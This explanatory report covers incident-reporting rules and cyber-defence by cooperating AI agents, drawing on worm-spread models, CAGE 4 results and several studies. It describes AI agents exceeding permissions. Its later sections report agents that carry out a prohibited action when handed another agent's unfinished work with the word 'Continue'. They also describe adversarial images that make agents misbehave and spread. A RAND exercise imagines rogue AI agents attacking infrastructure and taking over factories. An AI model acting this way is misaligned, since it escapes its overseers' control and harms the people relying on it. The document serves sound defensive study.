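Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All of these require something to have gone wrong already, though a breach of rights need not involve physical or financial damage. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also asks for a report within five days of a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Defending agents may fall outside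 the reporting duty in Article 73, because the Act's recitals say that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. If a defending agent wrongly disconnected a water company, the agent's provider might not have to report it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets thresholds that a firm can check during an incident. The firm must report an incident that affects a critical service and meets at least two of them. They include more than 10 per cent of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000. If a critical service is affected, a successful break-in that may lead to data loss is enough without a second threshold. If one of the 1,000 organisations were a bank and the poisoned update disrupted a critical service,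 the bank would have to report before it knew whether any data was gone.

The health regulations have the earliest trigger. Countries must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza, because waiting for a second case could delay the response too long. For other events, countries answer four questions about severity, unusualness, international spread, and restrictions on travel or trade, and report the event if at least two answers are yes. A defence network could keep a similar list of events that must always be reported, which might include theft of the key that the operator uses to sign updates, or evidence that an agent has altered its own records.

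These deadlines are all too long for authorising a response in progress. PyPI's administrators removed the poisoned package after about half an hour, long before any of the deadlines. Legal reports are more useful for finding patterns and warning others, if somebody uses them. Under SB 53, they go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen as a result.

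### Why serious incidents go unreported

Gomez and colleagues blame under-detection on four design patterns, one of which is the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may discover that somebody has stolen a model but not know what the thief does with it, so proof of harm arrives after the best chance to intervene has passed. The researchers would drop the requirement when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can observe both the risk and its results. Dropping it everywhere would produce far more reports, many of them false alarms, so a short list of exceptions is probably better.

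Another pattern is to assess every incident separately. Gomez and colleagues cite the Grok chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might score level 2 or 3, but millions of them together are a severe harm. DORA partly remedies this by requiring firms to assess repeated incidents together if they share an apparent root cause and occur at least twice in six months.

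Some legal thresholds are also hard to test in the time available. An engineer cannot easily establish during an incident whether it infringes EU law on fundamental rights. SB 53's threshold of 50 people is clear, but it leaves out moderate harm. The researchers give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but reaches neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage.

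The remaining pattern is to treat a continuous harm as a single event. Psychological harm from chatbots, for example, has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Harm of this kind would permanently trigger a rule that responds to any harm, but would never trigger one that waits for a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on a normal level of harm and escalating when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

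This would suit a network that always has some false alarms. The 1,000 agents produce about ten an hour. If their mistakes are independent, 25 or more in one hour would happen by chance less than once in two years, so 25 would be a reasonable trigger for calling the operator. If the agents share their mistakes, surges will be more common, but the operator would want to know about those too.

Changing the triggers is not enough if developers have no data to report. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them. A law that relies on developers to report would miss such a campaign whatever threshold the law set.

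### Exchanging plans before an attack

Organisations that haven't seen one another's plans may discover during an attack that the plans clash. In an earlier example, the operator sends a repair through the service just after half the agents have disconnected. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such problems in advance. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios, giving the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps. In the example, it could ask the operator to provide a second way of delivering the repair.

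Firms have good reasons not to disclose their plans. Mengesha acknowledges that vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and their freedom to decide later. The proposed incentives include lighter regulation, access to public computing power and government contracts for firms with good plans. Firms might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But the bond could make plans vaguer, because it is much harder to show that a firm broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" than a promise to disconnect within ten minutes of three warnings. The registry would have to reject vague plans for the bond to work. AI companies are willing to disclose something, since they already publish some triggers in their safety policies. But those policies mostly concern their own models and give others little idea of what to expect from the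 companies in an emergency.

Attackers could also exploit the plans. If they learn that organisations disconnect after three warnings, they know how many to fake. Mengesha would restrict access to the filings while leaving the scenarios more widely available. Fewer people could then read the filings, but the registry would hold everybody's defence plans in one place, which makes it a target. Leaving out the exact thresholds would be safer. The operator needs to know that agents may disconnect and for how long to discover the clash over the repair, but not how many warnings it takes. However, members would then share less of their reasoning, which Mengesha considers essential to the exchange.

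Partial participation is less of a problem. If only 100 of the 1,000 organisations file plans, the operator can still prepare for those 100. Mengesha also cites a climate cooperation experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in support of the registry. In the experiment, groups stopped cooperating when they did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. That evidence is indirect, because a registry would reduce uncertainty about what other members will do but not about where the danger begins. Mengesha suggests starting with a few willing organisations and regular exercises, which would test at little expense whether the exchange helps.

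Governments would need the legal power to carry out their own plans. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. A government could then demand data quickly or restrict a service for a limited time, subject to the courts. The institute also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which countries agreed on relatively quickly because a full draft had existed for years. A false alarm could activate automatic emergency powers, just as it could trigger an automatic shutdown, so the powers should expire unless somebody renews them.

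### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in responding to an attack without such preparations. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

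The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

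In the first half, the participants could not settle who was behind the attack. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response to an act of war, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They considered it very hard to prepare for both, but found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An escalation message could likewise list the rival explanations and mark the actions that suit all of them.

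Participants in every run wanted to shut down the systems at risk, but they did not know which were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or what it would do to the economy. Private companies own most of these systems. The government had no ready way to work with the companies on a selective shutdown, and would also have depended on network owners for information about how the AI was behaving.

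After learning that the attacker was a rogue AI, the participants wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China, set up beforehand. In one run they realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate any of this. In two runs, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

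RAND chose a scenario with an extreme loss of control, so the exercise doesn't show how likely such an attack is. It also doesn't prove that the things participants asked for would work. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with some of them available, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, to see whether they help.

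## How fast warnings and responses spread

The faster a threat grows, the more harm a slow approval does. Most research on this question concerns computer worms and dates from the years after 2001, when several outbreaks spread across the internet before anyone could organise a defence. One of them, Slammer, infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines in less than ten minutes, according to Kannan and colleagues. The results below come from equations, simulations and one laboratory test, not from defences in daily use.

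### How a threat grows

The usual starting point is an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

*di/dt = βi(1 − i)*

Here *i* is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *di/dt* is how fast that fraction grows. The contact rate *β* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Multiplying *β* by *i* accounts for attempts by all the infected machines, and the factor 1 − *i* excludes attempts on machines that already have the worm. At first few machines are infected, so hardly any attempts are wasted and the infection grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/*β*. Later most attempts reach machines that are already infected, so growth slows and the curve flattens into an S shape.

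In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, applied this equation to Code-Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Code-Red tried internet addresses at random, and there are 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. For a worm that tries *r* addresses a second, the contact rate is therefore:

*β = r × number of vulnerable machines / 2³²*

At ten attempts a second, each infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and the number of infections doubles about every 14 minutes.

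Those figures are averages, and chance has a large effect early in an outbreak. In simulations, similar worms infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines within four hours, but more than 80 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks. Moore and colleagues therefore judged defences by how they performed in 95 per cent of outbreaks, since a system built for the average outbreak would regularly fail. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a similar equation, with recovery added, for attacks that spread among language-model agents.

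### What delay costs

Suppose a threat is spreading among the 1,000 organisations in the running example, and the number affected doubles every ten minutes. Five have been affected when an agent asks for approval to act. If the answer takes 30 minutes, the number doubles three times, to 40. If the number doubles every minute, it reaches 40 after a three-minute wait.

At that speed, a 30-minute wait would be useless. If the attackers divide the targets among the machines they have captured and never try the same target twice, they can spread from one victim to all 1,000 in ten minutes, because ten doublings make 1,024. If they choose targets at random, as in the equation, they reach half the organisations in ten minutes and 97 per cent in 15.

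An approval procedure that does no harm when a threat spreads slowly can be ruinous when one spreads quickly. Pre-authorised limits could allow for this, for example by requiring approval only while the number of confirmed victims takes more than an hour to double. However, the doubling time is hard to estimate from the first few victims, because early spread depends so much on chance.

### How many rounds a warning needs

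A warning can spread in the same way. If each warned agent warns four others every 30 seconds, the number of warned agents can at most quintuple each round. Four rounds reach at most 625 agents, so reaching all 1,000 takes at least five rounds, or two and a half minutes.

Five rounds are enough only if the agents almost never contact one that already has the warning. When they pick recipients at random, these repeat contacts become more common as the warning spreads. On average, about 450 agents have the warning after four rounds, 910 after five, and all but two or three after six. Reaching the last few usually takes a seventh round, which brings the total time to three and a half minutes.

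Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, give a formula for the expected number of rounds when each of *n* agents can contact any other and makes *k* calls a round:

*rounds ≈ ln n / ln(1 + k) + (ln n) / k*

The first term covers rapid growth, and the second covers the time taken to reach the last agents. For 1,000 agents and four calls, the total is about six rounds. The formula is accurate to within a constant number of rounds. Losing messages has the same effect as making fewer calls. If half of them go missing, four calls have the effect of two, and the warning needs about ten rounds, or five minutes.

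Agents that have heard nothing can also ask others for news. If every agent makes four calls a round and warnings pass in both directions, about four rounds are enough to warn everyone, because nearly everyone the last few agents ask already knows. Doerr and Kostrygin show that much of this advantage disappears if messages get lost or if an agent can answer only one caller at a time. The agents would also have to keep asking when there was no attack, so 1,000 agents would make 8,000 calls a minute.

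When a threat doubles every minute, the seven rounds matter less than when the first warning goes out. Suppose an agent detects the attack after five minutes, when it has reached about 30 organisations. Three and a half minutes later, when every agent has the warning, the attack will have reached about 270 at most, and probably far fewer because the agents that heard early are already blocking it. But if a person spends ten minutes approving the first warning, the attack reaches 97 per cent of the organisations before the warning is sent. This is a good reason to let agents send warnings without approval, even if they need approval to act on them.

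### When the worm and the warning spread together

The calculation above gives only an upper limit because it ignores the agents that start blocking before the warning has reached everyone. In 2003, Nojiri, Rowe and Levitt, in *Cooperative Response Strategies for Large Scale Attack Mitigation*, modelled the worm and the warning together with a pair of equations. In their network, each of *M* members guards several hosts (individual computers) and exchanges warnings with *F* partners. The fraction of members on alert, *c*, changes as follows:

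*dc/dt = (Fσ/α) × a × c(1 − c)*

The fraction of infected hosts is *a*. Each warning has a weight *σ*, and a member goes on alert once the weights of the warnings it has received add up to *α*. The part *c*(1 − *c*) has the same form as in the worm equation because members on alert pass the warning to those that are not. The factor *a* appears because members give their warnings more weight as they see more infection attempts.

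The fraction of infected hosts changes as follows:

*da/dt = Ka(1 − a) × [(1 − c)²(1 − 1/M) + 1/M]*

*K* plays the same role as *β*. A member on alert blocks the worm's traffic in both directions, so an attempt on another member's host gets through only if neither member is on alert, which has probability (1 − *c*)². Three-quarters of these attempts fail if half the members are on alert, and 99 in 100 fail if 90 per cent are. One attempt in *M* stays inside the attacker's current network, where nothing blocks it.

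Nojiri and colleagues then simulated a worm spreading among 729 members with eight vulnerable hosts each, or 5,832 hosts in total. Each infected host infected one more in every time step. Each warning had a weight of three and the threshold was seven, so a member needed three warnings to go on alert. When members had 16 partners each, they held the worm to less than 20 per cent of hosts, and it peaked after 15 steps. When they had eight partners each, the worm infected nearly 50 per cent.

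The equations help to explain the difference: warnings depend on *a*, so they spread slowly while there are few infections. With 16 partners, warnings start to grow faster than the worm only when it has infected about 13 per cent of hosts, and with eight partners, about 23 per cent. These figures use the simulation's settings and assume that few members are on alert yet. Having more partners also makes false alarms spread further.

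Fewer hosts also became infected when the researchers planned who warned whom than when members had random partners. They linked the members so that a warning could get from any one of them to any other in very few steps. The same method would link 1,000 agents with four partners each so that no two were more than five steps apart, which matches the minimum of five rounds. But an attacker who obtained the plan would know which agents to disable in order to delay the rest.

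The scheme did badly against slow worms. Members that had seen no attack for a while removed their blocks, on the assumption that owners had repaired their machines, and the worm kept spreading.

### Equals or a hierarchy

Nojiri and colleagues simulated a network of equals, but their preliminary work suggested that a hierarchy would do better against very fast worms. Suppose the 1,000 agents report to ten coordinators, who report to one central body. A warning then travels two steps up and two down. At 30 seconds a step, it reaches every agent within two minutes, compared with three and a half for equals that choose their contacts at random. If a person at each of the two upper levels spends ten minutes on the warning, the total rises to 22 minutes. If one coordinator fails, its 100 agents do not receive the warning.

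A hierarchy has another advantage, unrelated to speed. The researchers point out that a central authority can order one member to accept a loss for the good of the rest, which a member among equals would refuse to do. But the authority can give orders only to members under its control, while equals can pass warnings across any boundary. A network could use both by having agents warn one another directly and letting the central body decide only on actions that affect everyone, such as closing the shared service.

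### What to block, and where

Agents also have to know what to block once the warning arrives. Moore and colleagues compared two blocking methods by simulating the Code-Red worm. They assumed that every network took part and received each warning at the same time, and they counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

Blocking by address, which means ignoring all traffic from machines known to have the worm, was fully effective if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. This limit follows from the growth equation, because an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find a new victim. If other machines start ignoring it before then, it infects fewer than one machine on average and the outbreak dies out.

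Blocking by content means discarding any message that contains the worm's code. It allowed a reaction time of up to two hours, because one description of the code is enough to stop every copy, including those on machines nobody has identified yet.

Faster worms leave much less time for either method. At 100 attempts a second, ten times Code-Red's rate, limiting infections to 10 per cent required blocking by address to start within three minutes, or blocking by content within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even blocking by content had to start within about two minutes. Any approval has to fit within these times too.

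The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used a map of the internet from July 2001, blocked Code-Red by content and kept the reaction time at two hours:

| Where the blocking happens | Routes between networks covered | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of 75% of networks | 75% | More than 25% |
| The 20 largest internet providers | 97% | Less than half |
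| The 40 largest internet providers | 99% | Less than 5% |

A few large providers achieve more than thousands of smaller networks because they carry other people's traffic and can block it on the way. The operator in the running example has a similar advantage over agents that block the poisoned update individually.

Gaps in coverage also limit what a faster reaction can achieve. The 100 largest providers covered 99.7 per cent of routes, but they could not reliably stop a worm that made 100 attempts a second from reaching 18 per cent of machines, even if they reacted in less than a second. The worm spread through the remaining 0.3 per cent of routes.

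### Sending warnings or reading them from the traffic

Warnings use network capacity, which may be scarce during an attack. In their model of 100,000 firewalls, Kannan and colleagues compared ordinary warnings with a method that needs no separate messages. When a firewall detects that its own network is infected, it marks the suspicious traffic it sends out. The receiving firewall can discard that traffic, and the mark also alerts it to the attack.

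These implicit warnings require almost no extra resources and go straight to the networks under attack. They also spread faster when the worm does. Explicit warnings, which each firewall sends to others at random, add relatively little. If a network makes *s* attack attempts a second and its firewall sends *E* explicit warnings a second, the infected share falls roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + *E*/*s*). At the assumed rate of 20,000 attempts a second, sending 2,000 explicit warnings a second would reduce infections by only about 9 per cent.

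But implicit warnings stop if the worm stops sending, and a well-designed worm could do that in any network whose firewall had detected it. Only explicit warnings would then still work. Kannan and colleagues were therefore developing a scheme that would begin with implicit warnings and switch to explicit ones later in the outbreak.

They also worked out that local detection can stop an outbreak without warnings from other networks if each infected network infects, on average, fewer than one other before its own firewall detects the worm. If the average is 1.5, local detection alone saves about 40 per cent of vulnerable networks, and if it is two, about 20 per cent.

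The main test used a worm as fast as Slammer, with about two million vulnerable machines. Without any defence or network congestion, it would have infected 99 per cent of them in 0.6 seconds. The firewalls took 0.2 seconds on average to detect it, which put the number at two. With warnings, more than 95 per cent of networks escaped infection, even if only a tenth of all networks took part.

This result looks far more encouraging than those in *Internet Quarantine*, but Kannan and colleagues counted only the tenth of networks that took part. The rest could still infect one another. The test also began with only ten infected networks. When the attack started from 50,000 machines in different networks, only 49 per cent escaped, even though every network took part.

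### Attacks that adapt and choose their targets

The models above describe worms that use the same method everywhere and mostly find their victims at random. AI agents could instead vary their methods and choose their targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that one shared signature can neutralise an ordinary worm because every copy behaves the same way, and that defenders lose this advantage against agents that adapt at each step.

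*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built for research and released in an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm runs a freely available language model on the graphics processors of machines it has captured, and works out a separate attack for each target. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20 machines. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, but other copies tried again by different routes. It also used published information to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

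*Internet Quarantine* notes in a footnote that if every copy of a worm looks different, each needs its own signature, so blocking by content works no better than blocking by address. At Code-Red's speed, this would cut the available reaction time from two hours to 20 minutes. Software updates would also be less effective. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, explains in AFP's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have. Some of these are reused passwords or badly configured databases rather than software bugs.

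Agents could warn one another about the worm's behaviour instead of its code. The laboratory worm used unusual network ports and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another, and defending agents could look for both. This might not work for long, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment and a real attacker would probably add some.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network because adapting to each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. Its growth was also roughly linear at first, perhaps because processing power limited its pace more than the number of copies did. At three machines a day, a 30-minute wait for approval would allow less than a tenth of an extra infection on average, whereas the same wait in the earlier example multiplied the number of victims by eight. Guan and colleagues expect the time available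 to respond to shrink as models become more efficient.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 about small AI models on devices such as television boxes. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that a worm using such a model would probably take days to copy itself, but would be hard to eliminate because it would have no central off switch. The company called its estimate rough because it relied on one type of device and one earlier network of hijacked machines.

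The laboratory network was an easy target because every machine had at least one weakness and could be reached from all the others, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Dividing a network into segments with few connections between them would reduce how many machines each infected one could attack. In the growth equation, this lowers *β* before any attack begins, so it helps even if no warning arrives.

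Adaptive attackers also undermine the assumption, built into Nojiri's equations, that a member on alert blocks every attempt. With an ordinary worm, defences that stop one attempt usually stop them all. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what happens when each attempt is different. If a target has *n* layers of defence and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts gets through is:

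*1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ*

If a defence has ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attempts have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through at least once, while 1,000 attempts have a 19 per cent chance. Adding seven layers brings that chance back below one in 1,000, so a modest increase in defence makes up for 200 times as many attempts. This holds only if the layers fail independently, and they would not if they all relied on the same AI model.

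Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have broken once stays broken. Suppose there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is then just under 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in 100 million. Shared warnings could raise the detection rate by telling each agent what to look for. They would also allow a repair made after one attack to stop other attackers who have found the same weakness, a benefit that Lohn's calculation leaves out.

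Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Against these attackers, how long agents keep a warning matters more than how fast it spreads. If an attacker visits one organisation a week, an agent that discards warnings after a day will never connect two of the visits.

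## Experiments with AI agents that defend a network together

The firewalls in the worm studies followed rules that people had written. Researchers have since tested agents that learn to defend a network by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and agents built on language models. Nearly all of this work takes place in simulators, because nobody can let an untrained agent practise against real intruders on a company's network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defending agent in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

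### Five agents guarding one network

CAGE Challenge 4 is the standard test for teams of defending agents. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, runs it as part of a series of public competitions on a simulator called CybORG. The first two challenges had a single defender, according to *CybORG++* (2024), while the third and fourth were for teams.

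In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), five agents guard seven zones of a network, with one agent covering all three headquarters zones. The attacker starts in a contractor's network. Simulated employees work throughout, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker in. Over 500 steps, an agent can look for intruders, set up decoys, remove malicious processes, restore a machine from a clean copy, or block traffic between zones.

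Each agent sees only the zones it guards. At every step it can send the others one byte, or eight yes-or-no values, and the rules don't define what the values mean. Castro and colleagues used five of them to mark whose zones an attack seemed to come from, two to show how badly the sender's own zones were compromised, and one to show whether the sender was busy. Such a short message gives the other agents the sender's conclusions without the evidence for them.

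All five agents share one score. It starts at zero and falls when employees lose work or cannot reach a service, or when the attacker completes a damaging action. Overreacting also lowers the score, because employees cannot use a machine while an agent is restoring it.

Two entries with published code are now the usual points of comparison. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections, scored −193.68. H-MARL Expert, in which a top-level controller chooses between three specialised routines, scored −129.53. Rice and colleagues reran both and got nearly the same results.

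### Whether messages helped

KEEP sent no messages, so a team can do fairly well in this test without them. Castro and colleagues retrained KEEP's agents with the one-byte messages and compared four teams: five idle agents, five KEEP agents, five language-model agents, and four KEEP agents with one language model. They did not test the same team with its messages switched off, so these results don't show whether communication helps in CAGE 4.

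The KEEP agents did better than the team of language models. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because KEEP had trained on the same network and scoring system. The language models' prompts explained the task, the rules and the possible actions, but did not mention that this was a simulation with a score. The models were also small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini, and each line-up played only two episodes. Current models might do much better. Some of the mistakes were simple misunderstandings. Until the prompt defined the "Remove" action, for example, a model treated it as disconnecting a machine rather than deleting malicious processes.

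The language models were also slow. An experiment took 45 seconds on average with KEEP agents and 78 minutes with the fastest language model. The latter is less than ten seconds a step for all five agents. That would be fast enough against a theft that takes five minutes, but not where a defence must act within milliseconds.

Cooperation matters more when no single action is enough. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a convoy of military trucks in which an attacker feeds false positions to the lead vehicle's navigation system. One agent had to block the false data. Another then had to reset the navigation system, which had accepted the false position and would otherwise have rejected the true one. The agents successfully defended the convoy and recovered from the attack.

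In Cheah and colleagues' system, each low-level agent controls one kind of action, and a higher-level agent chooses between them. The researchers rejected a network of equal agents because each would receive the others' information one time step late and might already have acted wrongly. The agents would also have to train together as a fixed group, making it harder to reuse one of them elsewhere.

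### What a CAGE 4 score is made of

Rice and colleagues found that most of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert comes from a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine. H-MARL Expert led by 51 points in the researchers' tests, and 40 of those points came from ordering fewer restorations.

Only 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restorations were correct by its own criterion for when a machine needs restoring. A hand-written rule that the researchers tried was correct 65.2 per cent of the time and recovered more machines, but it scored 333 points less than KEEP, almost entirely because of the charge.

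Chance also has a large effect on the scores. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 scenarios, while only 4.65 points separate the first and second entries on the competition's leaderboard. When the researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times, the results ranged from −317 to −190.

Changing the attacker affected scores the most. Against an attacker that took control of machines faster and spent more of its time disrupting services, KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's to −843, about six times their usual losses. H-MARL Expert still scored higher, but a team's usual score is a poor guide to how much damage a different attacker would do.

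### A cure that spreads like the infection

The agents in CAGE 4 defend ordinary computers. Other experiments deal with attacks on the agents themselves, in which a harmful message or image makes one agent misbehave and pass the message or image to others. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that spreads by the same route as the attack.

The simulation has 128 agents, all running a model that reads text and images. Each agent keeps an album of ten images and remembers its last three conversations. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair picks the image that best fits its recent conversations and asks the other about it. An attacker who controls one agent can plant an image that makes the model give harmful answers and that the agents' search system ranks far above the rest. Agents therefore keep choosing this image, and it soon reaches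 almost all of them.

The defender controls only a few agents, which make and spread a cure as follows:

1. A cure-bearing agent uses a language model to inspect its own answers.
2. If an answer looks harmful, the agent takes the image behind it and adjusts the image until the search system ranks it even higher. This also removes the harmful effect. Alternatively, the agent can start from a harmless image.
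3. The agent replaces the harmful image in its album with the cure and shows the cure to others in ordinary conversation.
4. The other agents' search systems now prefer the cure, so these agents stop spreading the harmful image and spread the cure instead.

In the main experiment, four of the 128 agents carried this defence and the agents talked for 64 rounds. The researchers measured the current infection rate, the share of agents misbehaving in a given round, and the cumulative rate, the share that had misbehaved at least once. The ranges below cover four versions of the attack and both ways of making the cure:

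| | No cure | Four cure-bearing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest current rate | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Current rate at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Cumulative rate at round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The cure therefore ended the outbreak but did little to prevent infections. That may be enough if an infected agent only gives bad answers for a while. If its first harmful action were to delete a company's records, the cure would arrive too late for most owners. With 16 cure-bearing agents instead of four, the cure appeared earlier and the highest current infection rate fell to about 40 per cent.

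The inspection step did not have to be very accurate. With a single check, the inspecting model missed harmful answers in 12.5 per cent of test cases and raised false alarms in 2.8 per cent. Using three checks reduced the misses to 3 per cent but increased the false alarms to 7.9 per cent. A missed image does little harm because a cure-bearing agent will probably meet it again, and with only four such agents there are few false alarms.

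An attacker can obtain the cure and use it to design a stronger image. When the researchers tried this, infections rose again but to a much lower peak. They argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because the cure only has to rank highly, while the attacker's image must also cause harm.

All 128 agents used the same small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the same search system. The researchers point out that this helps the attack spread, which makes the test harder for the defence. But it may also help the cure spread, since an image tuned to one search system may not rank highly in another. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen among 1,000 organisations with different models.

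If the agents had separate owners, those owners would also have to consent. Cowpox changes what agents store and choose to show, so it works on agents that the defender doesn't control and needs no change to their software. An owner might welcome that during an outbreak, but nobody in the experiment had to ask for permission.

### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

A fault may also begin without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, explain how one agent's mistake could grow into a collective failure such as the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They borrow four states from the study of epidemics and apply them to a session, meaning one agent's work on one task:

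- *Susceptible:* the session contains nothing unsafe.
- *Exposed:* it has received part of an unsafe plan but has not acted on it.
- *Infected:* it is following the plan and can pass it on.
- *Recovered:* the agent has corrected itself, or someone has isolated or reset the session.

The model's weights never change, so the same model can be infected in one session and not in another. A session that recovers can be infected again.

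A first infection can arise by accident. If the chance is one in 100,000 for each decision, and 1,000 agents make 100 decisions each, the chance of at least one such accident is about 63 per cent. Whether it spreads depends on three quantities. An infected session passes its plan to others at a rate *λ*, each recipient adopts it with probability *q*, and infected sessions recover at a rate *γ*. If all sessions are alike, one infected session produces on average this many new ones:

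*R₀ = λq / γ*

The fault dies out if *R₀* is below 1, and the expected total number of infected sessions is then 1/(1 − *R₀*). Suppose an infected session reaches four others before it recovers, and each adopts the plan with probability 0.2. *R₀* is then 0.8, and one accident leads to an average of five infected sessions, including the first. Halving the time to recovery halves *R₀* to 0.4 and cuts the average total to fewer than two. If the probability of adoption were 0.4 instead, *R₀* would be 1.6 and the fault could spread through the network. When agents run different models, each pair of models needs its own figure, and the threshold depends on all of them.

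The equation behind Cowpox has a similar threshold. If an infected agent infects its partner with probability *β* and recovers with probability *γ* in each round, the infection dies out when *β* is less than 2*γ*. Otherwise, a fraction 1 − 2*γ*/*β* of the agents stays infected. Cowpox works by lowering *β* and raising *γ*.

Wu, Ying and colleagues tested how readily a recipient adopts an unsafe plan. They wrote 20 scenarios, including some on incident response and network checks, and ran each once under three conditions. The agent received a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or another agent's half-finished work with the prohibited action ready to run and the single instruction "Continue". A model that the researchers had modified to produce unsafe plans wrote the half-finished work. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the prohibited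 action:

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that rarely does something prohibited on its own may therefore still complete a prohibited task for another agent. If *q* were as high as the values in the last column, *R₀* would stay below 1 only if an infected session reached fewer than 2.5 others before recovering when *q* is 40 per cent, or fewer than about one when *q* is 95 per cent.

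The experiments support only part of the model. They cover a single handover, so no fault passed from one agent to a second and then to a third. The researchers also did not measure how often infected sessions contact others or how quickly they recover, and nobody can calculate *R₀* for a real network without those figures. Twenty normal tasks are too few to measure rare accidents, since a model with no failures in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate of almost 14 per cent.

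In a separate check, the researchers demonstrated a route by which a fault could spread between supposedly independent agents. Two test environments in separate software containers could exchange data over a network that the testing software set up by default. Disabling the receiver's network stopped this. No agent discovered the route by itself in that check.

When the researchers cut the inherited work short, GLM-5.3 Flash carried out the prohibited action in six of the 22 cases where a complete command remained, and in none of the 38 where it did not. This suggests that a defending agent handing over an unfinished response could reduce the risk of prohibited actions by sending its evidence but leaving out the next command. The recipient would also have to check its own authorisation before acting, as Wu, Ying and colleagues recommend.

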